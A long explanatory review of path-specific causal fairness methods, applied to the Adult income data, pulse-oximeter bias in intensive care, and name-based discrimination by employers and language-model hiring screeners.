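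The causal graph comes from Nabi and Shpitser. Sex $A$ affects marital status $M$, education $L$, work $R$ (type of employer, occupation and weekly hours) and income $Y$. Marital status affects education, work and income, education affects work and income, and work affects income. Age and nationality, $C$, are background causes. Chiappa bars the direct path from sex to income and every path that starts with $A \to M$, without arguing for this choice. Sex may still affect income through paths that start with $A \to L$ or $A \to R$.

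The Adult data are convenient but do not test fairness well. The outcome is what people earned, so the data contain no decision that could be fair or unfair. In the graph, income never affects marriage, and marriage affects education, even though many people finish school before they marry. The extract also covers only people who were working, so it leaves out women who gave up their jobs when they married. This is a selection problem like the one at Berkeley.

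Accuracy on Adult is also hard to interpret. About 76% of the people earned $50,000 or less, so a program that predicts this for everyone is right about 76% of the time. An ordinary model with the inputs above scores about 83%, only seven points higher.

### Correcting one woman's record

Chiappa first explains the correction with linear equations. In this invented version, $A = 1$ for women, $M$ is years of marriage, $L$ is years of education, and the prediction $\hat{Y}$ is in thousands of dollars:

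$$M = 6 + 2A + U_M, \qquad L = 15 + A - 0.5M + U_L, \qquad \hat{Y} = 10 + 3L - M - 4A$$

A woman has been married for 10 years and has 13 years of education, so the ordinary prediction is $10 + 39 - 10 - 4 = 35$. To correct it, with men as the baseline:

1. Infer the background terms. $U_M = 10 - 8 = 2$ and $U_L = 13 - 11 = 2$.
2. Recompute marriage without the effect of sex. $M' = 6 + 2 = 8$.
3. Recompute education from the corrected marriage, but keep the direct effect of sex on education, because that path is permitted. $L' = 15 + 1 - 4 + 2 = 14$.
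4. Predict from the corrected values and drop the direct effect of sex on income. $10 + 42 - 8 = 44$.

The prediction rises by 9. The direct path accounts for 4 of this, the path through marriage alone for 2, and the path through marriage and then education for 3. Counterfactual fairness would also remove the direct effect of sex on education in step 3, giving 13 years of education and a prediction of 41.

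Because the equations are linear, the correction adds the same 9 to every woman's prediction. A second woman, with 8 years of marriage and 11 of education, goes from 31 to 40, so the difference between the two women stays the same. If Nabi and Shpitser's constraint removed the same two effects of sex, their averaging would give both women 43. Kilbertus and colleagues' approach would keep education but give marriage a weight of $+1.5$ to cancel marriage's influence through education. This would remove the barred effect, but also discard any other information about income that a person's marriage might provide.

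### Replacing the equations with a neural network

The correction can fail if the equations are wrong. Suppose the effect of sex on marriage varies with age, but the equation uses the same effect for every woman. The variation it misses ends up in $U_M$, which then differs systematically between women and men. A prediction that uses $U_M$ brings back some of the influence the correction was supposed to remove.

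To handle more complicated data, Chiappa uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that infers hidden variables. One part of the network takes a person's record, excluding income, and produces a probability distribution over the hidden variables, which play the role of $U_M$ and $U_L$. The other part reconstructs marital status, education and work from their causes and these hidden variables, and predicts income. Training adjusts both parts together to fit the recorded data.

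The correction then follows the same order as before. For a woman with actual sex $a$, baseline $a'$ and inferred hidden variables $h$, the program draws

$$m' \sim p(M \mid a', c, h_M), \quad l' \sim p(L \mid a, c, m', h_L), \quad r' \sim p(R \mid a, c, m', l', h_R)$$

and predicts income from $a'$, $c$, $m'$, $l'$ and $r'$. It does this 500 times and averages the predictions.

Even a flexible network can leave information about sex in the hidden variables. Chiappa therefore adds a penalty during training for any difference between the distributions of these variables for women and men. The difference is measured by the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

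In their 2018 preprint, Chiappa and Gillam tested the method on data where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They altered the Berkeley records so that admissions favoured men. A model that used only the department predicted 67.9% of decisions correctly, and one that also used sex predicted 71.6%. The corrected predictions were right 67.1% of the time, close to the target of 67.9%.

### Accuracy and remaining unfairness

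For the Adult data, the preprint reports results from four stages of training. The penalty began after step 5,000. The last column gives the remaining difference between women and men in the hidden variable for marital status, multiplied by 10,000.

| Training steps | Ordinary accuracy | Corrected accuracy | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 82.9% | 81.7% | 610.9 |
| 8,000 | 82.9% | 80.2% | 6.7 |
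| 15,000 | 82.7% | 79.4% | 3.0 |
| 20,000 | 80.6% | 74.0% | 3.2 |

In its first 3,000 steps, the penalty reduced the difference by 99% and lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points. The last 5,000 steps did not reduce the difference at all, but they lowered accuracy by more than five points, which left the corrected predictions less accurate than always answering "no".

For the 2019 version, Chiappa varied the strength of the penalty instead. Corrected accuracy fell from 81.2% without a penalty to 73.4% with the strongest one. Chiappa considered about 78% a fair accuracy because the histograms of the hidden variables looked similar for women and men at that setting. Chiappa compared the histograms by eye and did not measure how much barred influence remained in the predictions.

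Chiappa also ran Nabi and Shpitser's method on the same data. Without a constraint, the barred effect was an odds ratio of 3.64. Accuracy was 73.8% with a cap of 3.7, which is too high to constrain the model, and 73.4% with a cap of 1.05. Almost all of the loss in accuracy therefore came from averaging over people's records, as in the later simulations by Nabi and colleagues. On a smaller German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, Chiappa's own correction kept accuracy at 76% at every strength of the penalty.

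### The recanting witness

In the Adult graph, every path that starts with $A \to M$ is barred, so marital status only ever needs its changed value. Suppose someone objects to the influence of marriage on income through working hours but accepts its other influence. With $R$ now standing for long hours, the graph is

$$A \to M \to R \to Y, \qquad M \to Y$$

and only the longer path, through $R$, is barred. To change a woman's sex along that path, we need the hours that go with the marital status she would have had as a man. We then need the income that goes with those hours and her actual marital status. Marital status must carry both values at once. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl called such a variable a recanting witness in 2005, by analogy with a witness who changes testimony. The problem needs at least four variables, because there must be two routes from the witness to the outcome.

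If there are no hidden common causes, women's chance of a high income after this change is

$$\sum_{m,m',r} P(M(a){=}m,\ M(a'){=}m')\; P(r \mid m')\; P(Y{=}1 \mid m, r)$$

We can estimate the last two factors from data. The first is the share of women who have marital status $m$ and would have had $m'$ if they had been men, but no dataset records both statuses for the same woman.

Suppose half of the women and half of the men are married. Long hours are worked by 80% of married people and 20% of unmarried people. With long hours, a married person has a 70% chance of a high income and an unmarried person 20%. With short hours, everyone has a 10% chance. The formula then needs four numbers:

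| Woman's actual status | Her status as a man | Chance of high income |
|---|---|---|
| Married | Married | 58% |
| Married | Unmarried | 22% |
| Unmarried | Married | 18% |
| Unmarried | Unmarried | 12% |

If no woman's marital status would change, the average chance is 35%, the same as women's actual rate, so the barred effect is zero. If every woman's would change, the average is 20% and the effect is −15 percentage points. The second possibility is far-fetched, but both fit the data perfectly.

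Correcting an individual's record runs into a similar problem even without a recanting witness. To correct a married woman's record, we need to know whether she would have been married as a man. The linear equations give an answer only because they assume that $U_M$ adds the same amount for either sex, while the autoencoder's answer depends on the functions it learned.

### Bounds instead of a single answer

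To find the highest and lowest effects that the data allow, Wu and colleagues sort people by how each variable would respond to its causes. The example has four types of women: those who would be married as either sex, as neither, only as a woman, or only as a man. Nobody knows how many women belong to each type, but the shares must reproduce the observed data. The path-specific effect is a weighted sum of the shares, so linear programming can find its smallest and largest possible values, which here are −15 points and zero.

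No method can give a narrower range without further assumptions. The method also works when there are hidden common causes, because it allows a person's types for different variables to be related. However, the number of types grows very quickly with the number of causes. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes has 256 types, and one with five has more than four billion. For Adult, Wu and colleagues kept seven variables and reduced each to two values.

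In a simulation without hidden common causes, the true path-specific effect was 0.179. An earlier method put it between −0.261 and 0.266, and the new one between 0.177 and 0.184. With a hidden common cause added, every range was exactly 1 wide, for example from −0.45 to 0.55. A probability always lies between 0 and 1, so these ranges contain no information about what would have happened to the person.

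On the Adult data, Wu and colleagues estimated the effect of sex along all paths for eight groups defined by age, education and marital status. They counted an effect as fair if it changed the chance of a high income by at most 10 percentage points in either direction. Four groups were certainly treated unfairly, one was certainly treated fairly, and the data were not enough to classify the other three. In the worst case, changing sex altered the chance of a high income by between 44 and 53 percentage points. Their dataset has 65,123 records, which equals the full Adult dataset of 48,842 plus its test set of 16,281, so they may have counted the people in the test set twice.

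Their definition, PC fairness, also organises earlier criteria. Each one corresponds to a choice of barred paths and a choice of the facts on which to compare people:

| Earlier criterion | Barred paths | People compared by |
|---|---|---|
| No total effect | All | Nothing (whole population) |
| No direct discrimination overall | Direct | Nothing, or the trait |
| No indirect discrimination overall | Those through unjustifiable variables | Nothing, or the trait |
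| No direct discrimination against a group | Direct | The decision's other direct causes |
| No direct discrimination against an individual | Direct | The full record |
| Counterfactual fairness | All | The full record |
| Equal counterfactual error rates | Direct or indirect | The trait and the true outcome |

The missing combination is indirect discrimination against an individual. Wu and colleagues thought nobody had yet studied it, although it is much of what Chiappa's correction tries to remove. PC fairness can define it, but the bounds may be too wide to be useful.

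### Limiting how many people are affected

In *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2021), Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues wanted to protect individuals without assuming a particular form for the equations. They object that Chiappa's method is only guaranteed to work when background terms are added, as in the linear example. The method worked when the data fit this additive form, but in simulated data where one background term was multiplied by another variable, the corrected predictions remained unfair to some people.

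Their own target is the probability of individual unfairness, which is the chance that a random person's result changes when the trait changes along the barred paths. Data cannot determine this chance, but Chikahara and colleagues prove an upper limit on it. If $p$ is the share of people who would get a "yes" before the change and $q$ is the share who would get one after it, then

$$\Pr(\text{result changes}) \le 2\,[\,p(1-q) + q(1-p)\,]$$

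Both shares are population averages, which are easier to identify than individual effects. Training then penalises a high limit.

But the limit is low only when nearly everyone gets the same answer. If 5% of people get a "yes" both before and after the change, the limit is 19%. If 24% do, about the share of high earners in Adult, the limit is 73%, even for a classifier that sex does not influence at all. For the limit to fall to 10%, the classifier must give about 97% of people the same answer.

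The Adult results fit this concern. The new method's accuracy was 75.2%, compared with 83.2% for an unconstrained model, and always answering "no" would be about as accurate as the new method. Chikahara and colleagues call the loss of accuracy slight and the result comparable to that of Chiappa's method, which scored 73.4% in their tests. Chiappa also got 73.4% with the strongest penalty, but considered the method fair at a setting that scored 78%. Nabi and Shpitser's constraint scored 81.2% in Chikahara and colleagues' comparison, far above the 73.4% in Chiappa's tests, apparently because this version could use people's full records.

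The method doesn't need exact equations, but it still needs a correct graph without a recanting witness. It also assumes no hidden common causes, except in simple cases where other researchers' bounds are available.

### Images and continuous traits

Estimating the probabilities in these methods becomes impractical when a record is an image with thousands of pixels. In *SPARC*, Tian, He and colleagues (2026) instead train a neural network to meet the condition that, among people with the same true outcome, the input contains no information about the trait. For chest X-rays, one network alters the image while another is trained to predict the patient's sex from the altered image and the diagnosis. Training continues until the second network predicts sex poorly. Tian and colleagues prove that, under their causal graph, meeting this condition removes the barred effect. The condition is stricter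 than necessary, so meeting it may also remove harmless information.

In a simulation with known true effects, the barred effect fell from 0.284 to 0.027, while the permitted effect stayed at 0.171, close to its true value of 0.182. On a large set of real X-rays, the gap between the sexes in detecting pneumonia fell from 5.1 to 2.0 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 85.5% to 84.3%.

This approach permits any influence of the trait that passes through the true outcome. That is sensible for a disease that is more common in one sex, provided the recorded diagnoses are right. It would not suit the Adult data, where the true outcome is income, because it would permit every effect of sex on income, including the effects through marriage that Chiappa bars.

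*Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) uses rates of change for continuous traits such as age, because comparing every pair of values is impractical. If each year of age adds half a year of experience, and each year of experience adds $2,000 to predicted pay, then the effect of age through experience is the product of the two rates, $1,000 per year of age. This product must be zero along a barred path, while each rate along a permitted path must match the one in the real data, much as in Plečko and Bareinboim's rule for business necessity.

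Edström and colleagues prove that removing a trait's effect along a forbidden path can conflict with preserving the effect of a permitted influence. Suppose age may not affect predicted pay directly, but education may. If a year of education adds $3,000 to pay at every age, a predictor can meet both requirements. If it adds $2,000 at age 30 and $4,000 at age 50, no predictor can match both figures while ignoring age. The method then trades one requirement off against the other, and the user chooses which matters more.

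Simply forcing the barred effect to zero can also change the weights on permitted inputs. In their simulation, the true weights on three related inputs were −1, 1 and 1. Forcing the first to zero reduced the other two to about 0.5, so the permitted inputs took over part of the barred one's influence. Their method limits this by also penalising changes in the permitted weights. The method needs a causal graph but no fixed form for the equations. Because it relies on rates of change, it suits age better than a yes-or-no trait such as sex. In tests on the COMPAS data, the rates were sometimes a poor guide to the difference between two groups.

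### Assumptions that the data cannot check

All of these methods need a causal graph. Wu and colleagues allow for hidden common causes, but their ranges are wide as a result. The other methods generally have to assume that nothing unrecorded affects both a mediator and the outcome. The Adult data don't include health or family wealth, which could affect both.

Data can't always show which way an arrow should point. In the Adult graph, marriage affects education, and sex, age and nationality affect both, so reversing the arrow between marriage and education would fit the data equally well. But if education affects marriage, and every path through marriage is barred, education becomes a recanting witness: it passes on the influence of sex along both a permitted path, directly to income, and a barred path through marriage. The barred effect would then not be identifiable, even with complete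 data on everyone in the country.

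## Pulse oximeters in intensive care: race acting through a measurement error

A pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the finger, estimates how much oxygen a patient's blood is carrying. It tends to give higher readings for people with darker skin, so doctors who rely on it may not realise that such a patient is short of oxygen. The error resembles the test bias at the model college but is easier to study, because few people would defend letting race affect treatment through a faulty reading, and a blood test can measure the error.

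A pulse oximeter shines light of two wavelengths, 660 and 940 nanometres, through the finger. Haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs them in different proportions depending on whether it is holding oxygen. From the light that gets through, the device estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light. *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* (Barros, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2026) mentions this as the suspected cause of the bias. Staff can get a more accurate figure by testing blood from an artery, but the test is invasive and measures saturation at only one moment.

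### The size of the error

Most research has used race as a stand-in for skin colour. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, instead measured skin tone with an optical instrument in 903 patients at 24 English intensive care units. They tested five models of fingertip oximeter that the National Health Service had given covid patients to use at home, and compared 11,018 readings with blood tests taken at the same time. At the same true oxygen saturation, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin, depending on the model.

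A one-point difference matters when people act on a threshold. The health service told patients at home to seek help if their reading was 94% or lower. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the devices read above 94% in 1% to 27% of cases for light skin and 8% to 62% for dark skin. False alarms, however, were less common for dark skin. All five models also read too low at high saturations, where the upward shift could bring a reading closer to the truth.

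These were cheap home devices, and hospital monitors may behave differently. Two earlier studies, each of about 400 patients, disagreed about whether skin tone affects accuracy, though both used subjective assessments of skin tone. American regulators have proposed a standard for devices used in healthcare, but it would allow a 1.5-point difference across a similar range of skin tones, as large as the worst result in England.

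Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, also found a racial gap in records of 87,971 American hospital encounters. "Hidden hypoxemia", a reading of at least 88% when the true saturation is below 88%, occurred in 6.9% of Black patients and 4.9% of white patients. Among Black patients, 21% of those with hidden hypoxemia died in hospital, compared with 15% of those without it. But low oxygen is dangerous whether or not a device detects it, so this comparison does not show how many deaths the error caused.

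A 2024 review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, found too little evidence for firm conclusions about racial differences in the consequences of the measurement error. Studies had generally measured how often the error occurred separately from how patients fared, whereas a path-specific analysis is meant to connect the two.

The consequences are probably more direct where the reading helps define the diagnosis. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that scoring sleep studies by oxygen level identified roughly 20% fewer of the breathing events seen in airflow for Black participants than for white ones.

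### Why illness must stay in the decision

Race can also affect treatment because some groups are sicker than others. In an invented case, a Black patient has a true oxygen saturation of 87%, and the oximeter reads 1.5 points too high. Air pollution in the patient's neighbourhood has damaged their lungs. If they had been white, they would have lived elsewhere and had a saturation of 89%. The hospital gives extra oxygen when the reading is 88% or lower.

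| | Actual | Race changed along the error path only | Race changed along all paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| True saturation | 87% | 87% | 89% |
| Reading | 88.5% | 87% | 89% |
| Extra oxygen | No | Yes | No |

Counterfactual fairness compares the first and last columns. The decision is the same in both, so the hospital passes, even though a patient who needs oxygen is not getting it. The device error cancels the effect of the illness. If the hospital then bought an accurate device, this patient would get oxygen and the hospital would fail the test.

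Path-specific fairness avoids both mistakes if it prevents race from affecting the decision through measurement error but allows it to do so through illness. The pollution may well be an injustice, but the way to remedy it is to clean the air. A doctor who ignored its effects on patients would be withholding treatment from the people it had harmed.

### From the reading to the ventilator

In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) studied whether racial differences in oxygen measurements affect invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube. They used two public databases. The eICU database, which covers hospitals across the United States, supplied 37,222 admissions, including about 31,000 of white patients and 4,000 of Black patients. MIMIC-IV, from a single Boston hospital, supplied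 4,897 admissions, including about 4,000 of white patients and 400 of Black patients. Every stay lasted at least 24 hours and included an oximeter reading followed by a blood test within five minutes.

In their causal graph, race $A$ affects treatment $D$ directly and through two groups of mediators. $M$ contains vital signs and laboratory results, such as temperature and creatinine. $V$ contains the oximeter reading, the true saturation and the gap between them. $M$ can affect $V$, and both affect treatment. The background variables $C$ are age, sex and two scores for earlier illness. Zhang and colleagues isolate the path $A \to V \to D$. With $a$ for Black and $a'$ for white, the effect is

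$$\mathbb{E}[D(a)] - \mathbb{E}[D(a, M(a), V(a', M(a)))]$$

A positive number means that this path gives Black patients more treatment. If the graph is right and nothing unrecorded affects more than one of its variables, the second term equals

$$\sum_{c,m,v} \mathbb{E}[D \mid a, m, v, c]\,P(v \mid a', m, c)\,P(m \mid a, c)\,P(c)$$

Suppose that, among patients with the same background and other results, 30% of Black patients and 36% of white patients have low oxygen measurements. If doctors ventilate half of the Black patients with low measurements and a fifth of those without, they ventilate 29% of Black patients overall. If Black patients had low measurements as often as white patients, doctors would ventilate 30.8% of them, so the effect of race through the oxygen measurement is −1.8 percentage points.

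With real records, Zhang and colleagues estimate the second term in three steps.

1. Train a model on Black patients to predict treatment from everything on record.
2. Average its predictions over the oxygen measurements of white patients with the same background and other results.
3. Average again over Black patients' other results, and then over everyone's background.

They combine this with a second set of models, which reweight real patients to resemble the hypothetical ones. The combined estimate is "doubly robust", meaning that at each step it remains accurate in large samples if either the prediction or the weighting is right. Because a few unusual patients can get very large weights, Zhang and colleagues also rescale the weights to average one, which made the estimates much more stable in simulations.

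| Effect through oxygen measurements | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients ventilated | −0.21 percentage points (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 points (−0.56 to −0.36) |
| Length of ventilation | +2.3 hours (2.2 to 2.5) | +7.4 hours (6.9 to 7.9) |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the measurements hardly affect who goes on a ventilator but affect how long patients stay on one. They suggest that doctors may consider much more than oxygen when deciding whether to start ventilation. Most of the total racial difference in ventilation rates came through the mediators as a whole, which may reflect differences in health. When the researchers ignored the mediators in $M$, the apparent effect of the oxygen measurements grew and in some cases changed sign.

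The 95% intervals in brackets look too narrow, especially for a database with about 400 Black patients. They may measure only the precision of the average across 500 resampled datasets. If so, intervals for the effects themselves would be about 22 times as wide, and all four would probably include zero. The estimates also need caution because, in simulations with 32,000 patients modelled on each database, the method's average error for the ventilation rate was 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, about as large as the effects in the table.

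### What the estimate includes and leaves out

The isolated path includes more than device error because $V$ also contains the patient's true saturation. In the invented case, if $M$ did not record the lung damage, the method would change the true saturation from 87% to 89% along with the reading. The estimated effect would be zero, even though the device had deprived the patient of oxygen. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that $V$ includes variables that are not unfair in themselves, and keep them to capture the mechanism more fully. A narrower analysis could treat true saturation as a permitted mediator and change only how the device reads it.

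The study includes only patients who had a blood test, which creates a selection problem like the one at Berkeley. It leaves out anyone whose doctors ordered no test because of a falsely reassuring reading. Wong and colleagues found that staff ordered arterial tests in 5.6% of white patients' hospital encounters but only 2.8% of Black patients', despite similar scores for heart and lung failure. The study may therefore miss the people whom the error harmed most. For the patients who remain, doctors had at least one accurate measurement to correct the device, but the correction may not last. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of American veterans' hospitals, reports that a recent reading that matches the blood test is weaker evidence for Black patients than for white patients that later readings will be accurate.

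The effect is also not identifiable if something unrecorded affects both $M$ and $V$. Poor circulation could do this, since it may alter laboratory results and worsens the skin-tone error. The background variables don't include the hospital either. If Black and white patients in eICU tended to go to different hospitals, with different oximeters and different habits of ventilation, some of the difference between hospitals could be mistaken for an effect of the measurements.

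The result for length of ventilation is especially hard to interpret. The oxygen measurements were taken before ventilation began, so they can't show whether faulty readings misled doctors about when to stop. Readings that were too high might have delayed the start of ventilation, leaving patients sicker and in need of longer treatment. This explanation fits the large estimated effect in both databases when readings of 90% to 95% were 10 to 20 points too high. But it doesn't fit the finding that Black patients also had longer ventilation when readings of 80% to 90% were 10 to 20 points too low.

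Differences between the databases also make it risky to apply either result elsewhere. Patients in eICU were somewhat sicker before admission and spent longer on ventilators. The direct effect of race on length of ventilation had opposite signs, with longer treatment for Black patients in eICU and for white patients in Boston. Zhang and colleagues note that the longer ventilation through $V$ in Boston is broadly in line with reported racial differences in end-of-life care, but they do not claim to have explained it.

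### Letting an algorithm draw the graph

Zhang and colleagues drew their graph from medical knowledge. Causal discovery algorithms estimate a graph from patterns in the data, such as which variables become independent once others are held fixed. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026), Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues tested four of these algorithms on records of 299 people with heart failure and compared the results with a graph they had drawn with a medical expert. Gender was the protected trait and death was the outcome.

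The expert's graph had 27 links between variables. The best algorithm, ICA-LiNGAM, found 10 of them and added three that were not in the expert's graph. GES found six and added one. PC and FCI each found the same seven and added the same four. These counts ignore the direction of the arrows, so they make the algorithms look more accurate than they were.

Nagesh and colleagues then calculated the effects of gender under the expert's graph and under FCI's:

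| Effect of gender on death | Expert's graph | FCI's graph |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −6.88% | +3.17% |
| Indirect, all mediators | −4.48% | +5.03% |
| Through ejection fraction | 3.59% | 2.41% |

Ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. The direct and indirect effects both changed sign, but this is weak evidence that the graph matters because the standard deviations under the expert's graph were above 39%. The last row is also weak evidence. Ejection fraction is the only mediator in FCI's graph, so its effect should equal the whole indirect effect, but the published figures are 2.41% and 5.03%. Nagesh and colleagues used different statistical models for the two rows, and that choice seems to have mattered more than the change of graph.

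The stronger evidence is that every mediator in the expert's graph except ejection fraction became a background variable in FCI's graph. This moved these variables' contributions from the indirect effect to the spurious effect, which path-specific fairness does not count. An auditor using the expert's graph would have to decide whether to bar or permit the path from gender through kidney function, which is absent from FCI's graph.

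A missing arrow in a learned graph may only mean that 299 patients were too few to reveal a weak link. In the earlier lending simulation, leaving out one arrow made severe discrimination look compliant. An institution could also run several algorithms and publish the graph that makes its system look best. Auditors should at least rule out impossible arrows, such as one from a blood test to a patient's age, and report the effects under every plausible graph. If the verdict depends on an uncertain arrow, they need better evidence about that arrow before they can call the system fair.

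The expert's graph is also uncertain. It relies on one person's judgement and the medical literature, and it contains loops, which a causal graph cannot have. Its arrow from follow-up to death may also point the wrong way. The expert reasoned that poor follow-up makes death more likely, but the follow-up variable records how long staff monitored each patient, and death cuts that time short.

### How many patients a path harms

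Even a correct graph usually gives average effects, and an average can conceal harm to individuals. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, define harm along a path as the share of people whom that path makes worse off. They write 1 for receiving a treatment and 0 for not receiving it, $M$ for a mediator such as side effects, and $Y$ for health, where higher is better. Then

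$$\text{direct harm} = \Pr\{Y(1, M(0)) < Y(0, M(0))\}$$

$$\text{indirect harm} = \Pr\{Y(1, M(1)) < Y(1, M(0))\}$$

These shares do not add up to the total. In one of their examples, the treatment's direct effect harms half the population and its side effects harm the other half, but nobody is worse off overall because the other path makes up for each person's loss.

As with the Adult data, even a randomised trial can give only a range for each share. The same would be true of the share of patients harmed by the oximeter's error. Suppose a path analysis found that 63% of Black patients recover with the readings they actually get and that 65% would recover with accurate ones. The error would then prevent recovery for at least 2% of them. If it also helps many others by chance, it could prevent recovery for as many as 37%, which is everyone who does not recover with the actual readings.

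Recorded facts can narrow the range. Suppose half of these patients are severely ill and the rest are not:

| Patients | Recover with actual readings | Would recover with accurate readings | Share harmed by the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 30% | 35% | 5% to 35% |
| Less ill | 96% | 95% | 0% to 4% |
| All, averaging the two rows | 63% | 65% | 2.5% to 19.5% |

Yan and colleagues calculate such ranges for outcomes on any scale and use machine learning to take many recorded facts into account. They have not yet applied the method to patients' records. Their example with real data is an American experiment that offered poor families vouchers to move to better neighbourhoods, which improved adults' mental health on average. They estimate that the offer worsened mental health for 32% to 46% of adults through channels other than neighbourhood poverty. With a simpler estimator, the lower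 figure was 12%. The range for harm through neighbourhood poverty was too wide to be informative, at 4% to 94%.

These ranges give the share of people harmed but don't identify those people. A blood test can prove that a particular patient's reading was four points too high, but not that the patient would have gone on a ventilator sooner, or survived, with an accurate reading.

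## Names on job applications: changing only the perceived trait

The hospital and lending studies relied on assumed causal graphs. For the direct path from a trait to a decision, researchers can replace most of those assumptions with an experiment. In a correspondence experiment, they send employers fictitious job applications with randomly assigned names. If applicants called Emily Walsh hear back more often than applicants called Lakisha Washington, the gap must be due to chance or the name, and a large enough experiment can rule out chance.

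Write $A$ for the race that the name signals, $X$ for the rest of the application and $D$ for the employer's decision to call back. Among real applicants, race also affects schooling and work history, so there is an arrow from $A$ to $X$. Random assignment removes it:

$$A \to D \leftarrow X$$

The experiment then estimates $\mathbb{E}[D(a', X) - D(a, X)]$, the effect of changing the name while the rest of the application stays the same. Because the experiment assigns the name at random, Fawkes and colleagues' objection to data on real applicants does not apply.

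### Two experiments with employers

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago. They took distinctively Black and distinctively white first names from Massachusetts birth certificates and dropped any that people in Chicago did not readily associate with the expected race. Most employers received a stronger pair and a weaker pair of résumés, and one résumé in each pair had a Black name and the other a white name.

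Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate by 2.3 percentage points for white names but only 0.5 points for Black names, so the racial gap was about 4 points among the stronger résumés and 2 among the weaker ones. As at Berkeley, the average direct effect depends on which records are included, and in this study the researchers wrote them.

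Kline, Rose and Walters began a much larger experiment in 2019, reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent 83,643 applications to 108 large companies. At each company they applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs, each in a different county, and usually sent eight applications per job. About a quarter of applicants with white names heard back within 30 days, and a Black name lowered that chance by 2.1 percentage points.

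There was no significant average gap between men and women, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The fifth of companies that discriminated most by race accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating, and at most about one of these should be a false positive.

### Race, class and what a name suggests

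An employer who reads the name Latoya may picture someone from a poor family and react to that. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this with birth records that gave mothers' education. Black babies named Kenya, for example, had much better educated mothers than those named Latonya, so employers who cared about class should have preferred Kenya. But within each of the four groups defined by race and sex, names whose bearers had better-educated mothers tended to get fewer callbacks, although this could have been chance. A better address did not significantly narrow the racial gap either. Kline and colleagues also found no clear differences between first names within the same race and sex.

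These checks would miss an employer who assumes that everyone with a distinctively Black name grew up poor, because that employer would treat Kenya and Latonya alike. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) cites several studies in which Black names made people think of social class or a criminal record. Kline and colleagues doubt that such an assumption would help an employer in court, because judges would probably see beliefs about a group's average productivity as a pretext.

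Both experiments stop at the first contact, so they don't measure job offers or pay. They also can't include jobs people find through friends and relatives. Above all, they leave out every path that shaped real applicants' qualifications. Duke Power's diploma requirement would have passed a name test, since the company could have rejected everyone without a diploma, whatever their name.

### Language models as screeners

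Software now does much of the initial screening of job applications, and in June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday, which sells screening tools, must face class-action claims of discrimination. That month, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) reported in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* that they had tested how applicants' names affected the decisions of fourteen language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They wrote 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles for about 6,000 real entry-level job advertisements. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name. They gave each model one profile at a time and required a yes-or-no answer on whether to call the applicant back.

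The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names by 2.12 points, almost exactly the gap that Kline and colleagues found among employers. It also favoured men by 1.92 points. None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results are not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Ten of the twelve newer models tested on sex favoured women. The table gives results for four of the more recent models.

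| Model | Race gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 points in favour of Black names | 2.12 points in favour of women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 points in favour of Black names | 0.18 points in favour of women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 points in favour of Black names | None detected |
| GPT-5.4-mini | None detected | None detected |

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training, which adjusts a model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of text, first reversed the old bias and then began to remove it. This is plausible, but only one model in the study dates from before 2024, so the evidence for a reversal depends on that model. Comparing the same model before and after the later training would be a better test. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) covers both versions of ten open models, using Kline and colleagues' names. It concludes that the models' biases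 are correlated, so an applicant rejected by one model may face the same bias at the next employer.

A language model, unlike an employer, can decide on the same application under both names. Gemma-4-31B gave different answers in 547 pairs (2.3%), although its average gap was only 0.67 points. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, did so in 15% of pairs, with an average gap of 3 points. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average. Some may have nothing to do with race, since two white names might also get different answers. Testing pairs of names from the same group would show how many.

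### Why the studies disagree

Other studies of language models have reached different results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews several, including one in which models favoured white over Hispanic applicants in hiring emails and another in which they favoured white women in hiring and pay. Some of the disagreement must come from the models, which change quickly, and some comes from the cue used to signal the group. The same paper describes an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed the responses in different ways, and even the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue.

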